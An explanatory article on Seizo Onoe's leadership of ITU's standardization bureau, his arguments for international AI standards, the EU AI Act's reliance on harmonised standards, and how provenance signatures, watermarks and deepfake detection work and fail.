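# Seizo Onoe on international AI standards and ITU's AI for Good

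## Seizo Onoe, ITU and how an international standard is made

Seizo Onoe (born 1957) is a Japanese mobile network engineer who has directed the Telecommunication Standardization Bureau (TSB) of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) since January 2023. ITU is the UN agency for digital technologies. It began in 1865 as a body for coordinating telegraph signals (Alexander, 2026, *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*), and now has 194 member states and over 1,000 companies, universities and other bodies as members. It has three sectors. One manages radio spectrum and satellite orbits, and another helps poorer countries build and use networks. The third, ITU-T, develops technical standards, which are written specifications that let equipment and software from different makers work together. TSB is the secretariat of ITU-T.

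AI takes up a growing part of ITU-T's work, and since 2017 ITU has run AI for Good, a programme and annual Geneva summit on uses of AI. Onoe speaks for both, and argues that shared standards will help AI become widely used and trusted. His idea of what a standard can do comes from his time in the mobile phone industry.

### From Docomo to Geneva

Onoe joined NTT, then Japan's public telephone corporation, in 1982, and moved to its mobile company, Docomo, when it began in 1992. According to the curriculum vitae on *ONOE Seizo*, his campaign page from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, he ran radio network development from 2002 and research strategy from 2008. He was Docomo's chief technology officer from 2012 to 2017, and in 2021 he took charge of standardization strategy for the whole NTT group.

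During these years, Docomo was an early promoter of LTE, the fourth generation of mobile networks (4G), and it opened its own LTE service in December 2010. The industry calls Onoe "the father of LTE", a nickname that the European Commission's *Seizo Onoe* (2025) repeats. Thousands of engineers worked on LTE, and ITU's *Seizo Onoe* describes his role more modestly, saying that he "helped upgrade" the standard.

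In a Tokyo lecture in December 2025, printed as *国際標準化の動向* (2026) ("Trends in international standardization"), Onoe described how the mobile industry converged on LTE and what followed. In the first generation, countries ran incompatible systems, so a phone bought for one network was often useless on another and each manufacturer built for a small market. Later generations had fewer competing standards, until operators nearly everywhere settled on LTE. A chip or handset maker could then design one product for most of the world. Larger volumes cut the cost of each unit, competition between makers working to the same specification cut prices further, and travellers could use their phones abroad. Onoe added that smartphones are still expensive for people in developing countries.

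A partnership of regional standards bodies called 3GPP, not ITU-T, wrote the LTE specifications. ITU's radio sector set the performance requirements for 4G and recognised the technologies that met them. Onoe has also pointed out that a common standard does not guarantee success. In 2017 he announced a "second law", under which only even-numbered mobile generations become great successes. In the lecture, he judged that 5G has fit this pattern so far. The world shares one 5G standard, but operators are still discussing how to make money from it. He also disliked the 5G boom, in which people applied the label to things unrelated to 5G.

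Every four years, ITU's member states elect its five leaders at the Plenipotentiary Conference, its highest decision-making meeting, with one vote per country. On 30 September 2022, in Bucharest, they elected Onoe on the first ballot. He received 93 of 179 valid votes, three more than he needed. Bilel Jamoussi of Tunisia, a senior official in ITU's standardization secretariat, received 65, and Thomas Zielke, from Germany's economics ministry, received 21. The Japanese communications ministry's summary of the vote, *国際電気通信連合（ITU）電気通信標準化局長選挙* (総務省, 2022), and ITU's *Elecciones* both give these figures.

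Japan announced in June 2025 that it would nominate Onoe for a second term, and no other country put up a candidate. The states meeting in Doha still voted, and re-elected him on 13 November 2026. Neither the ministry nor ITU gave a tally, according to 日本時事新聞's *ITU電気通信標準化局長に尾上誠蔵氏が再選 2030年末まで2期目* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on both announcements. His new term runs from January 2027 to December 2030, and the rules allow no third. The same conference re-elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the United States as Secretary-General, the head of ITU, but replaced the sitting director of the development bureau, Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe, with Nele Leosk of Estonia.

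### Members, study groups and Recommendations

ITU-T calls its approved standards Recommendations. They are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Onoe described standards to the 2024 AI for Good summit as a "voluntary commitment to new ways of working together", according to the machine-generated transcript accompanying Digital Watch's *The role of standards in shaping a safe and sustainable AI-driven future* (2024).

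Members draft Recommendations in standing study groups, each responsible for one field. Every four years, members meet as the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly (WTSA), which sets priorities and divides the work. The October 2024 assembly in New Delhi agreed eight new resolutions, including Resolution 101 on AI, and revised 44 others. It also merged two study groups, reducing their number from eleven to ten. Restivo (2025), in *ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector (ITU-T)*, lists the groups by subject. Study Group 13 handles future networks, Study Group 17 security, and Study Group 21, formed by the merger, multimedia and cable television. The other seven cover subjects from tariffs and economic policy to the quality of phone calls.

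A Recommendation usually starts with a written contribution from a government or company that wants one. If the study group agrees to take on the subject, it opens a work item, and an editor assembles a draft that members debate over many meetings. Members work by consensus, so the chair looks for wording that nobody present continues to oppose rather than settling technical disputes by vote.

When the draft is ready, most texts take a fast route called the alternative approval process. The study group "consents" to the draft, and the secretariat posts it for a four-week last call. If no member sends a substantive comment in that time, the text becomes a Recommendation. If someone does, the experts try to resolve the comment first. Texts with consequences for policy or regulation take a slower route. Governments have a formal consultation period, and any of them can block approval at the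 meeting that follows.

Technical drafts on AI tend to take the fast route. ITU's *Executive summary* (2026) of one meeting of Study Group 21 lists a dozen drafts on the fast route, including one on generative AI in vehicles, and none on the slow one. Members also opened fourteen new work items. Attendance can be low. A second *Executive summary* (2026) describes another meeting on the group's work, at which 55 people from nine countries, 41 of them online, consented to eight drafts. Two of these dealt with running large AI models on phones and other equipment close to the user. Absent members can object during the last call, but they first have to notice the draft and have an engineer who can read it. In practice, consensus in ITU-T means the agreement of those who take part, not of all 194 states.

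Onoe told his Tokyo audience that the study groups had nevertheless approved over 300 Recommendations and supplements within a year.

### Y.3172, from focus group to Recommendation

ITU-T sets up a focus group when a subject is too new, or involves too many outsiders, for a study group to start drafting right away. A focus group is a temporary body that non-members can join without paying. It can collect use cases, agree on terms and write specifications, but it cannot approve a standard. It hands its results to a parent study group.

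Study Group 13 created a focus group in November 2017 on machine learning for future networks, including 5G. Operators wanted software that learns from data to predict traffic, find faults and adjust equipment, but they had no common description of where such software should sit in a network or how it should connect to the rest. The focus group worked from January 2018 to July 2020 and produced ten technical specifications, one of which proposed a single architecture. Study Group 13's members reworked that text as a draft Recommendation and approved it in June 2019, while the focus group was still working on other documents. It became Recommendation Y.3172, *Architectural framework for machine learning in future networks including IMT-2020*. IMT-2020 is ITU's name for 5G.

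Y.3172 divides any use of machine learning in a network into a chain of standard roles. Suppose an operator wants to predict when a mobile cell will become overloaded. A *source*, here the base station, produces measurements. A *collector* gathers them and a *preprocessor* puts them into usable form. The *model* makes the prediction. A *policy* stage applies the operator's rules to it, such as a rule that no change may cut off emergency calls. A *distributor* then sends the resulting instruction to one or more *sinks*, the equipment that acts on it. An orchestrator above the chain decides where in the network each role runs and can swap one model for another when conditions change. The Recommendation also includes a sandbox, a separate environment where the operator can train and test a model before using it on live traffic.

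With these roles fixed, an operator can in principle buy a model from one supplier and the data collection from another. The Recommendation describes how the parts fit together but does not specify which algorithm to use or how accurate a prediction must be, so two networks can both conform to it while one performs far worse. Later Recommendations filled in some of the detail, including one, listed in the British catalogue AI Standards Hub, on preparing trained models and putting them into service in such networks. Approval does not show that a standard is being used, and Onoe holds that a standard has no value until companies have built it into products and people use them.

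### What the Director can and cannot do

The Director of TSB did not have to decide anything about the substance of Y.3172. ITU's Convention, the treaty that sets out its officials' duties, lets the Director take part in the assembly and the study groups as an adviser. He organises the meetings, over 100 a year by his own count, and publishes the drafts. He selects the bureau's staff within a budget approved by the ITU Council, a body of 48 member states, but the Secretary-General has the last word on appointments. He cannot vote on a Recommendation or veto one.

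Onoe can still do a fair amount within those limits. He has reorganised TSB and given it a department for strategic engagement. He also changed the bureau's yearly roundtable for company executives. Firms used to send working-level staff, which made strategic discussion difficult, so Onoe required them to send top executives. He says companies now ask to attend. The meeting took place in Dubai for several years. Members then revised a resolution in New Delhi to ask for more varied venues, and the 2025 meeting was held in Munich.

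He can also draw attention to a subject. In January 2026 the Director reported the *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) to the members' advisory group, and in May TSB sent out a circular on the *International AI Standards Track during the AI for Good Global Summit 2026* (2026). Such workshops and reports help determine what engineers hear about and whom they meet, but a member still has to propose the work item and other members have to agree to it.

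His campaign material blurs this division somewhat. The candidacy that Bogdan-Martin (2025) passed on to member states in *Candidacy for the post of Director of the Telecommunication Standardization Bureau (TSB)* lists the merger of study groups and the new resolutions of the New Delhi assembly among his achievements. The members made those decisions at a conference that his bureau ran. He was more exact in the Tokyo lecture, where he credited his staff, the members' willingness to agree, and the former chair of one of the merged groups.

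### Counting ITU's AI standards

Onoe often cites the number of AI standards ITU has produced, which has risen fast. On 31 May 2024 he told the AI for Good summit that ITU had published over 100, with around 120 under development. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2024), from the same month, has a matching total of over 220. In March 2025 the figures were 120 published and 130 in preparation. By November 2025 Restivo, a programme coordinator at TSB, gave a total of more than 400. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), dated 30 March, has the latest figure of over 470.

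Most of that rise may come from a change in what was counted. The figures up to March 2025 were for standards, finished or in progress. Restivo's total also includes technical reports, and ITU's covers "AI standards and related publications", again including unfinished ones. A technical report may survey a field or explain a problem, but it is not something anyone can conform to. The rise from 250 to over 400 in eight months therefore does not measure how quickly ITU is making standards. In a December 2025 lecture, Onoe said that over 400 AI-related standards already existed, without mentioning that the total included related publications and unfinished work.

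A large part of the total concerns AI as a component of something else, chiefly telecom networks and the handling of images, sound and video. Y.3172 and Q.4081 are typical. CADE's *ITU adopts standard for monitoring AI systems in telecom networks* describes Q.4081, a Recommendation approved in January 2026 on checking that the AI systems in a telecom network stay accurate over time. ITU attributes more than 150 AI-related Recommendations to the multimedia group alone. One of that group's projects is JPEG AI, an image format that uses a trained neural network to compress pictures.

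Exceptions are becoming more common. As CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* explains, Recommendation F.748.77, approved in December 2025, sets out how to assess the performance, reliability and security of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. Study Group 5 has a standard for estimating the environmental impact of AI systems, and Study Group 17 is working on the security of AI agents, programs that act on a person's behalf. The count of 470 doesn't show how many such items it includes. It is also a different figure from the 800 or more entries in the AI Standards Exchange Database, which also covers the work of other standards bodies, including ISO and IEC, ITU's partners in the World Standards Cooperation.

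### AI for Good

TSB started AI for Good in 2017, more than five years before Onoe took over the bureau. The original purpose was to find uses of AI that could speed up progress on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, its 2030 targets in areas such as poverty, health and climate. The programme led to several focus groups, including one on health with the World Health Organization and, according to *AI/ML (Pre-)Standardization*, one on machine learning and 5G. It has since expanded from TSB to ITU as a whole, with over 50 UN bodies as partners. Onoe recalls that governance became more central to the summit after ChatGPT drew public attention to the dangers of AI. The summit now devotes a day to governance.

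The summit in Geneva combines speeches and technical workshops with robot demonstrations and competitions for start-ups and schoolchildren, and online sessions run during the rest of the year. The programme's online network grew from 27,000 members in May 2024 to over 55,000 in March 2026. The summit moved to a larger hall in 2025. ITU reports over 11,000 participants from 169 countries that year, but this figure includes a UN conference on the information society held alongside the summit. Onoe, in his lecture, counts them all as summit participants. According to ITU, industry sponsors were still paying for most of the programme in 2024, and it asked governments for voluntary contributions.

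The 2023 summit, the first of Onoe's term, filled its venue to capacity. In his 2024 speech, he promoted a new collaboration on AI standards and that day's workshop on watermarking, which marks AI-made media so that software can recognise it. He gave a keynote on the role of standards on the last day of the 2025 summit. The July 2026 summit week opened with a roundtable of ministers, executives and academics on how countries at every income level could build foundations for trusted AI. ITU also announced a focus group on the identity and behaviour of AI agents at that summit. Onoe put that subject first in his account of the week, *AI for Good 2026* (Onoe, 2026): "Agentic AI is moving very fast. Standards need to keep pace."

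## His case for AI standards: investment, regulation and poorer countries

Onoe has made his case for AI standards piecemeal, repeating four claims across summit speeches, interviews and short articles. Standards give companies the confidence to invest. They give regulators practical tools. They deserve trust because everyone can take part in writing them and decisions need consensus. Poorer countries have to be able to shape and use them.

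### Confidence to invest

"Standards are global business deals," Onoe told the AI for Good summit on 11 July 2025, according to the machine-generated transcript in Digital Watch's *The role of standards in shaping an AI-driven future* (2025). He meant that they record an industry's agreement on the way forward and so create "a confidence to keep innovating and investing". He said they had done this for networking and multimedia, and "must deliver this value for AI".

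He had described the mechanism a year earlier to the Japanese Standards Association, in its *Spreading Standards in Every Corner of the World* (2024). This "virtuous cycle", as Onoe calls it, is the history of LTE stated as a general rule. A shared specification lowers prices, more people buy, and the larger market gives companies a reason to build more products to the same specification.

In mobile networks, the rule rests on the fact that a phone cannot make a call unless it follows the network's protocol. A chip maker that backs the wrong protocol ends up with a product nobody can use, and agreement on one protocol removes that risk. A chatbot maker faces no comparable risk, because it reaches its customers over existing internet standards and its product works whether or not rival models follow the same specification.

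AI companies have grown without waiting for AI standards. UN Trade and Development put the global AI market at $189 billion in 2023 and projected that it would reach $4.8 trillion by 2033 (UN News, 2026). Only at the end of 2023 did ISO launch its AI management standard, which guides organisations in handling the technology and its risks. In a panel transcribed in Digital Watch's *Harmonizing High-Tech* (2024), Sergio Mujica, then head of ISO, called the standard the first of its kind in the world.

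The comparison with phones works better where an AI product has to connect to something another company made. ITU, ISO and IEC together wrote a very successful video compression standard so that one company's software could open a video compressed by another's. AI agents may be a similar case, since they have to deal with websites, payment systems and other agents that their makers do not control. Buyers may also want standards for checking quality. A hospital, for example, may put off buying a diagnostic system because it has no accepted way to check whether the system is any good. This is probably the most promising version of Onoe's claim for AI, but his 2025 speech contains no example of an investment held back by a missing standard.

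Onoe has said that companies tell him they have no staff to spare for standards work. He was talking about industry in general, not AI firms, but the complaint is hard to reconcile with the idea that standards are deals companies need. Timing is another problem. On the morning of Onoe's 2025 speech, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, called the usual cycle for developing standards "not fit for purpose" for AI, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025). Onoe answered that ITU, ISO and IEC had set up new forms of collaboration to keep up. A standard that arrives after companies have chosen their designs can still make products more compatible, but it is too late to give anyone the confidence to start.

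### Practical tools for regulators

At the AI Governance Day on 29 May 2024, before that year's summit, Onoe said that policy and regulation can set rules and that standards "can provide practical tools to uphold these rules", as edited in ITU's *AI Governance Day*. One of his examples was security controls, which specify what engineers should build when a law requires only that personal data be safe. In another, telephone regulators and companies that measure service quality had together defined good service.

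Two points in the same report limit the claim. In an ITU survey, 85% of the member states that replied had no AI regulation, so most had no AI-specific rules for a standard to support. ITU also described a "governance paradox", in which the available technology was not adequate for monitoring, checking and controlling AI systems. This limits what standards can do, because a committee can only write down tests that researchers already know how to perform.

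The EU's AI Act is a good test of Onoe's claim because it gives standards a central role. The Act places its heaviest product requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as software used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure. It states those requirements in general terms and leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard gains a *presumption of conformity*, which means the authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies can ignore the standard, but they must then show by other means that they comply.

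An ITU Recommendation does not carry this presumption. European bodies often adopt international standards as their own. Philippe Metzger, the head of IEC, told the 2024 panel that at least 80% of European standards in his organisation's field are IEC standards or derive from them. This route has been harder for AI. Reports by the Commission's own research service found important elements of international standards work out of line with the Act. When Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigates corporate lobbying, asked about these reports, the European Commission (2025) replied that its request to CEN and CENELEC dealt with the relation between international and European work, and that harmonised standards had to cover every element of the legal requirements.

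In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the European standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note with updates to October 2026. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, so companies would have had to comply without the standards. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, as Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reported, and the Parliament and the Council of member states passed it in 2026. The rules will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. One reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was to let companies have the standards before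 they have to meet the requirements. Member states had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the Act.

So far one harmonised standard is in place. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). It describes how a company should organise responsibility, documentation and control throughout an AI system's life. The two bodies wrote in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that "this standard changes everything". According to the same announcement, EN 18286 mainly supports the Act's Article 17, on quality management, and is one of the first in a larger set of standards. The others were still in development in October 2026, and the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.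 It points the makers of those models to a code of practice, which brings no presumption of conformity.

This partly supports Onoe, since European lawmakers considered the tools important enough to delay the rules until companies had them. But his phrase suggests that the rules come first and the standards then serve them, whereas in Europe the missing standards helped delay the rules for stand-alone systems by sixteen months. Two private bodies therefore had a large influence on when a public law would start to protect people, such as job applicants whose CVs are sorted by software. Who writes the standards matters more when a law relies heavily on them.

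### Inclusion and consensus

Onoe's answer is that everyone can. In the July 2025 speech, he said the process behind a standard should be "inclusive, transparent" and guided by shared hopes for a better world. He said ITU offers this because "all participants' voices are heard" and every step needs consensus. He had said almost the same in May 2024, and he repeated it in his foreword to ITU's (2025) report on the 2025 summit.

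This is a promise to participants, and taking part is expensive because a standard can take years of meetings and someone has to pay for engineers' time and travel. Onoe acknowledged in the JSA interview that the cost keeps developing countries away. ISO's president, Sung Hwan Cho, told the 2025 panel that developing countries make up more than a third of the over 60 members of the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. That is a respectable share for a technical committee, though it doesn't show who writes the drafts. Mujica had made a similar point the year before, saying that standards bodies had to engage developing countries actively, not just invite them.

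Companies have less trouble paying. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55% of the 143 members it counted on the CEN and CENELEC committee on AI represented companies or consultancies, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. Onoe, however, told JSA that companies make the most significant technical contribution and that he wanted more of them involved.

That is reasonable for a radio protocol, where a bad choice mostly hurts the companies that made it, but less so for software that ranks job applicants. The seller can pay someone to follow the draft for three years, while the applicants probably don't know the draft exists. Here, treating standards as business deals conflicts with hearing every voice, and Onoe has not said how he would reconcile the two. Consensus helps only partly, because it lets a small delegation hold out against a bad text, but large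 companies and states can afford to attend every meeting and hold out for longer.

Consumer groups sometimes take part in writing standards. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardization, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But the work is hard for outsiders to follow. The European Trade Union Confederation wrote in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) that all ongoing projects were confidential. The German standards body DIN (2026) charged at least €149.80 for a draft of EN 18286. ITU is more accessible in this respect, since anyone can download most of its finished Recommendations for free.

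In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It objected that CEN and CENELEC do not have to disclose who works on the standards and do not publish minutes of their meetings, and that the Commission had failed to ensure a balance of interests, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. In her view the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the two bodies to account, and it reviews the substance of a standard before approving it. But she also urged the Commission to press them for more openness, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*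 (2026). Her decision concerns the Commission and not ITU, which has governments as members, but it is relevant to Onoe's claim because she treats consensus among those present as insufficient when a standard will help to implement a law.

Human rights bodies also worry that technical choices about AI can affect people's rights without anyone having discussed those effects when making the choices. A standard for surveillance cameras, for instance, might include a data field for a person's ethnicity, and every product built to it could then record that. The UN Human Rights Council has called on standards bodies to take such effects into account. Tomas Lamanauskas, ITU's deputy head, gave ITU's reply in a March 2025 speech, *Standards help unlock trustworthy AI opportunities for all*. He accepted that standards affect privacy, freedom of expression and access to information. He said ITU, ISO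 and IEC aim to build a human rights "lens" into their standards, and ITU has taken this up with the UN's human rights office.

Lamanauskas conceded the main point of the criticism, but he described a goal and a partnership and named no check that a draft must pass before approval. Without such a check, the safeguard depends on whether someone who knows about human rights happens to read the relevant draft.

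### The standardization gap

Standards "support global access to new tech capabilities to leave no one behind", Onoe told the AI for Good summit on 9 July 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Bridging the AI innovation gap* (2025). The *standardization gap* is ITU's term for the difference between richer and poorer countries in their ability to shape, obtain and apply standards. Onoe puts the most emphasis on applying them. He told JSA that it was important for developing countries to help write standards, but that ITU needed to pay more attention to how those countries use them. His economic argument, which he made to Telecom Review, is again that the virtuous cycle makes services affordable.

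In his July 2026 article on that year's summit, Onoe gave three figures for how far behind many countries are. Only 32 countries have data centres specialised for AI. Developing countries outside China have half of all internet users but less than 10% of data centre capacity. An estimated 2.2 billion people do not use the internet. He named no sources, but all three match earlier figures. Oxford University researchers counted the 32 countries in 2025, the International Energy Agency published the comparison between users and data centres the same year, and ITU's own statistics for 2025 put 2.2 billion people offline. The count of countries was about a year old when Onoe used it, and many data centres had been under construction in the meantime.

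The figures show a shortage of infrastructure and money more than a shortage of standards. Lamanauskas put the world's gap in digital infrastructure investment at $1.6 trillion. A common specification may make servers somewhat cheaper, but it will not fund data centres or make the electricity supply reliable. Onoe seems to agree, since in the same article he listed unaffordable smartphones and unreliable electricity among the obstacles and urged countries to keep investing in broadband and data centres. He made a narrower and more convincing claim for standards. Very few countries can build all the chips, models and applications they need, so most will have to buy from others. Open standards would give them more choice about "who to buy from, who to partner with, and on what terms".

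ITU has three programmes that bear on the gap:

- **Bridging the Standardization Gap** is the oldest. ITU trains people from developing countries to take part in standards meetings and pays some of their travel costs. Under Onoe it has also begun to support people who apply the standards at home.
- **The AI Skills Coalition** began in September 2024, as Onoe (2024), in *Help us ensure that AI standards create a better world*, announced. It offers training in AI to groups from regulators to students, and had over 50 courses online by March 2025.
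- **The AI for Good Lab**, which Onoe described as new in July 2026, is meant to help developing countries combine AI products, skills, standards and policy.

There is little evidence of results. The campaign page from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists the launch of a new gap programme and of the AI Skills Coalition among Onoe's achievements, but gives no figures for what either has changed. In July 2025, Onoe noted that most participants in ITU's AI competitions were students from Africa, and said, "I find that powerful." Their participation is a good sign of interest and talent, but entering a competition is still far from editing a Recommendation. Better evidence would be a rise in the number of drafts that developing countries propose, or in how many of their networks and public services use the resulting standards.

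### What he means by safe AI

Onoe called for "safe and secure and trustworthy AI" in his summit speech of 31 May 2024, according to Digital Watch. He did not define the terms, but his examples include security controls that protect personal data, tests of whether an AI system performs as its maker promises, ways to verify where a picture or video came from, and identities for AI agents. At the 2024 Governance Day, he named fakes and misinformation as part of the "negative side" of AI (the transcript has "defects", almost certainly for "deepfakes"). Engineers can at least try to write specifications for these problems.

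Onoe did not mention catastrophic risk or loss of human control over AI in his summit speeches of May 2024 and July 2025, or in his articles of October 2024 and July 2026. A web search also found no statements by him on loss of control or superintelligence, though he may have discussed them elsewhere. Others have raised the subject at ITU's events. The 2024 Governance Day programme published by IT-Online had a session on AI safety and risk, separate from the standards session where Onoe spoke. At the 2025 summit, Brian Tse of the firm Concordia AI listed loss of control among the main risks of AI and recommended precautions even if it is currently improbable, according to eTrade for all. Metzger came closer to the subject than Onoe did on their 2024 panel, describing ISO and IEC guidance on human oversight of AI systems and linking it to the question of "how good or how bad AI will be for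 humanity".

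## Standards for authentic media and for the identity of AI agents

A deepfake is a picture, recording or video that AI has made or altered so that someone appears to say or do something they never did. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. Buttle and Parokkil write in *Building Trust in Multimedia Authenticity Through International Standards* (2025) that cloned voices and faces can also defeat biometric security checks. As fakes improve, people have more reason to doubt genuine recordings, which helps anyone who wants to deny being in one.

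Since 2024, Onoe has promoted standards for showing where media came from, and since 2026, he has also promoted standards for showing whom an AI agent acts for. Both kinds of standards depend heavily on digital signatures.

### The authenticity collaboration

On 31 May 2024 Onoe told the AI for Good summit that standards to verify authenticity and provenance were "one of the top priorities" of a collaboration announced the day before, according to Digital Watch. The summit held a workshop on AI watermarking the same day. The workshop led to the decision to set up the AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration, according to ITU's *AI and Multimedia authenticity standards collaboration*. ITU convenes the group on behalf of the World Standards Cooperation.

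Other members include the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC; the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology; and Witness, a human rights organisation that works with video. Tech.eu's *Geneva sets standards for trust in the age of AI* (2025) also names the JPEG group, Germany's Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and the picture agency Shutterstock, where the collaboration's chair, Alessandra Sala, is a senior director. The collaboration's own list includes no social media company, although Google, Meta and TikTok belong to C2PA. That absence matters because platforms decide whether any record of a picture's origin reaches viewers.

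On 11 July 2025 Onoe launched what he called "two landmark papers" from the collaboration. The papers are surveys and advice, not standards. The secretariats of ITU, ISO and IEC prepared them, and they did not need approval from the three bodies' members.

The technical paper, which the Japanese Standards Association has reissued with a translation as *Technical Report on AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards*, describes 34 standards and specifications, some still in draft. It sorts them into five clusters:

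- **content provenance**, for recording where a file came from and how it changed;
- **trust and authenticity**, for checking that content is genuine and nobody has tampered with it;
- **asset identifiers**, which are unique codes for pieces of content;
- **rights declarations**, including ways for a website to refuse the use of its content in AI training;
- **watermarking**.

Each entry gives the responsible body, the status and a few sentences of description. This makes the paper a useful directory, but a newspaper choosing between two standards could not use it to find out which works better.

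The paper set out to find gaps but describes them only in general terms. It calls on standards bodies to harmonise overlapping standards and develop frameworks that work together. It also suggests new watermarking techniques for AI-made media and trial projects to increase adoption. The main problem it describes is therefore that there are too many partly competing specifications and too few people use them. The list has no separate cluster for detection, but it includes H.VADS, criteria for assessing services that check whether a video is authentic.

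In their policy paper for regulators, Buttle and Parokkil offer a matrix for deciding what to regulate, whether to make the rules voluntary or mandatory, and how much effort to spend. They also point out that many countries have no clear law on making and using synthetic media, which leaves questions of consent, ownership and responsibility open.

The collaboration has since published an updated technical paper and a second policy paper, which covers how laws in different regions are developing. In *Building trust in AI-generated media*, Sala presents both papers and argues that neither detection tools nor regulation can solve the problem alone. She wants laws on deepfakes to treat media literacy as fundamental.

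The 2025 technical paper lists draft ITU guidelines for implementing digital watermarks. In June 2026, Study Group 17, ITU's security group, approved ten Recommendations through its slower approval process. The watermarking guidelines were the only text up for approval that failed, according to ITU's summary, which gave no reason.

### One photograph, three techniques

Suppose a photojournalist takes a picture of a flooded bridge with a camera that supports C2PA's specification. The camera computes a *hash*, a short string of characters that would almost certainly be different if anyone changed the image. It puts the hash into a record with details such as the time and the camera model, and signs the record with a secret key. The file also carries a certificate, in which an organisation vouches that the key belongs to that kind of camera.

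At the newspaper, an editor crops and brightens the picture. Her software keeps the camera's record as part of the history, lists the edits, computes a new hash and signs again. A reader's software can then recompute the hash. If it matches and the software trusts the certificate, the reader knows which camera and program signed the picture, and that nobody has altered it since. If someone paints a second bridge into the picture with a program that ignores C2PA, the hash no longer matches.

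JPEG Trust, an ISO and IEC standard, helps users act on such information. It collects *trust indicators*, which can come from provenance records, detection tools or fact-checks, and lets users weigh them against their own *trust profile*. A newspaper might require a camera signature in its profile, while an advertising agency might accept generated images if the file identifies them as generated.

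All of this depends on a trustworthy signer. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its authenticity service and revoked its certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign a picture the camera had not taken. Even a camera that works correctly will sign a photograph it takes of a deepfake on a screen.

The newspaper now posts its picture on a social platform, which compresses the image and discards the attached data, including the signed record. Readers then cannot tell the picture from one that never had a record. This is common. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA data to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it was not real, in a description they had to open. In the same month Indicator, a publication on digital deception, reported that platforms had correctly labelled only about 30% of 516 AI-generated test posts.

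A *watermark* is more likely to survive because it is part of the image. Software slightly changes the brightness or colour of many pixels, in a pattern that people do not notice but a matching detector can find. If the newspaper had embedded an identification number as a watermark, a reader's tool could recover it from the compressed copy and use it to look up the full signed record. The newspaper would have to keep that record online, and the reader would need the right detector.

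AI companies mostly use watermarks for a different purpose, to mark their generators' output. Google said in November 2025 that its SynthID system had marked over 20 billion items. The photograph of the bridge has no such mark, but that is only weak evidence that it is real. Researchers who examined 50 widely used image generators in 2025 found that only a minority marked their output adequately, so a forger can choose one that does not.

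A determined person can often remove a watermark. In 2025 researchers at the University of Waterloo tested a general removal method against several leading schemes, and even the most resistant watermark was detectable in only 43% of images afterward. Forgers can also add marks, and in a 2026 report on media authentication Microsoft warned of attacks that make a genuine picture look AI-generated. Microsoft compared dozens of combinations of techniques and found that results were most reliable when a watermark linked to a signed provenance record.

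*Detection after the fact* needs no cooperation from the photographer, the newspaper or the platform. A program trained on real and generated images checks a picture for statistical traces that generators leave and estimates the probability that it is fake. The program might correctly classify the compressed photograph of the bridge as "probably real", but it could not identify who took it or what the editor changed.

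Such estimates are least reliable on media circulating online, where people most need them. Deepfake-Eval-2024, a test collection published in March 2025, consists of material that circulated on social media in 2024. Open-source detectors scored about 50% lower on its videos than on older collections, and nearly as much lower on its audio and images. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts. These results are for the generators of 2024, and detectors have to keep up with each new one. A standard such as H.VADS could give buyers a common way to compare detection services, but it would not make the services more accurate.

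None of the three techniques can prove that a picture gives a true account of events. A camera can sign a photograph of a staged scene, and a genuine photograph of a flood can mislead if its caption is false. Buttle and Parokkil call the deliberate use of facts out of context to cause harm "malinformation", and point out that people often overlook it when they discuss fakes.

### The legal duty to mark AI-made content

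Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating images, sound, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Systems that only assist with standard editing, such as brightening a photograph, are exempt. People and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial, though the rules are lighter for art and satire.

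These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. In the package that delayed the high-risk rules, lawmakers also gave generators already on the market by that date more time to start marking their output, but that extension ended on 2 December 2026.

The technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Each of these terms needs a specification. A provider can call its watermark robust because it survives compression, and a regulator can disagree because cropping destroys it. They need to agree on which changes a watermark must survive and how often. Interoperability requires similar agreement, because one company's detector generally cannot read another's watermark. The Act therefore lets providers take account of the state of the art, which technical standards may reflect.

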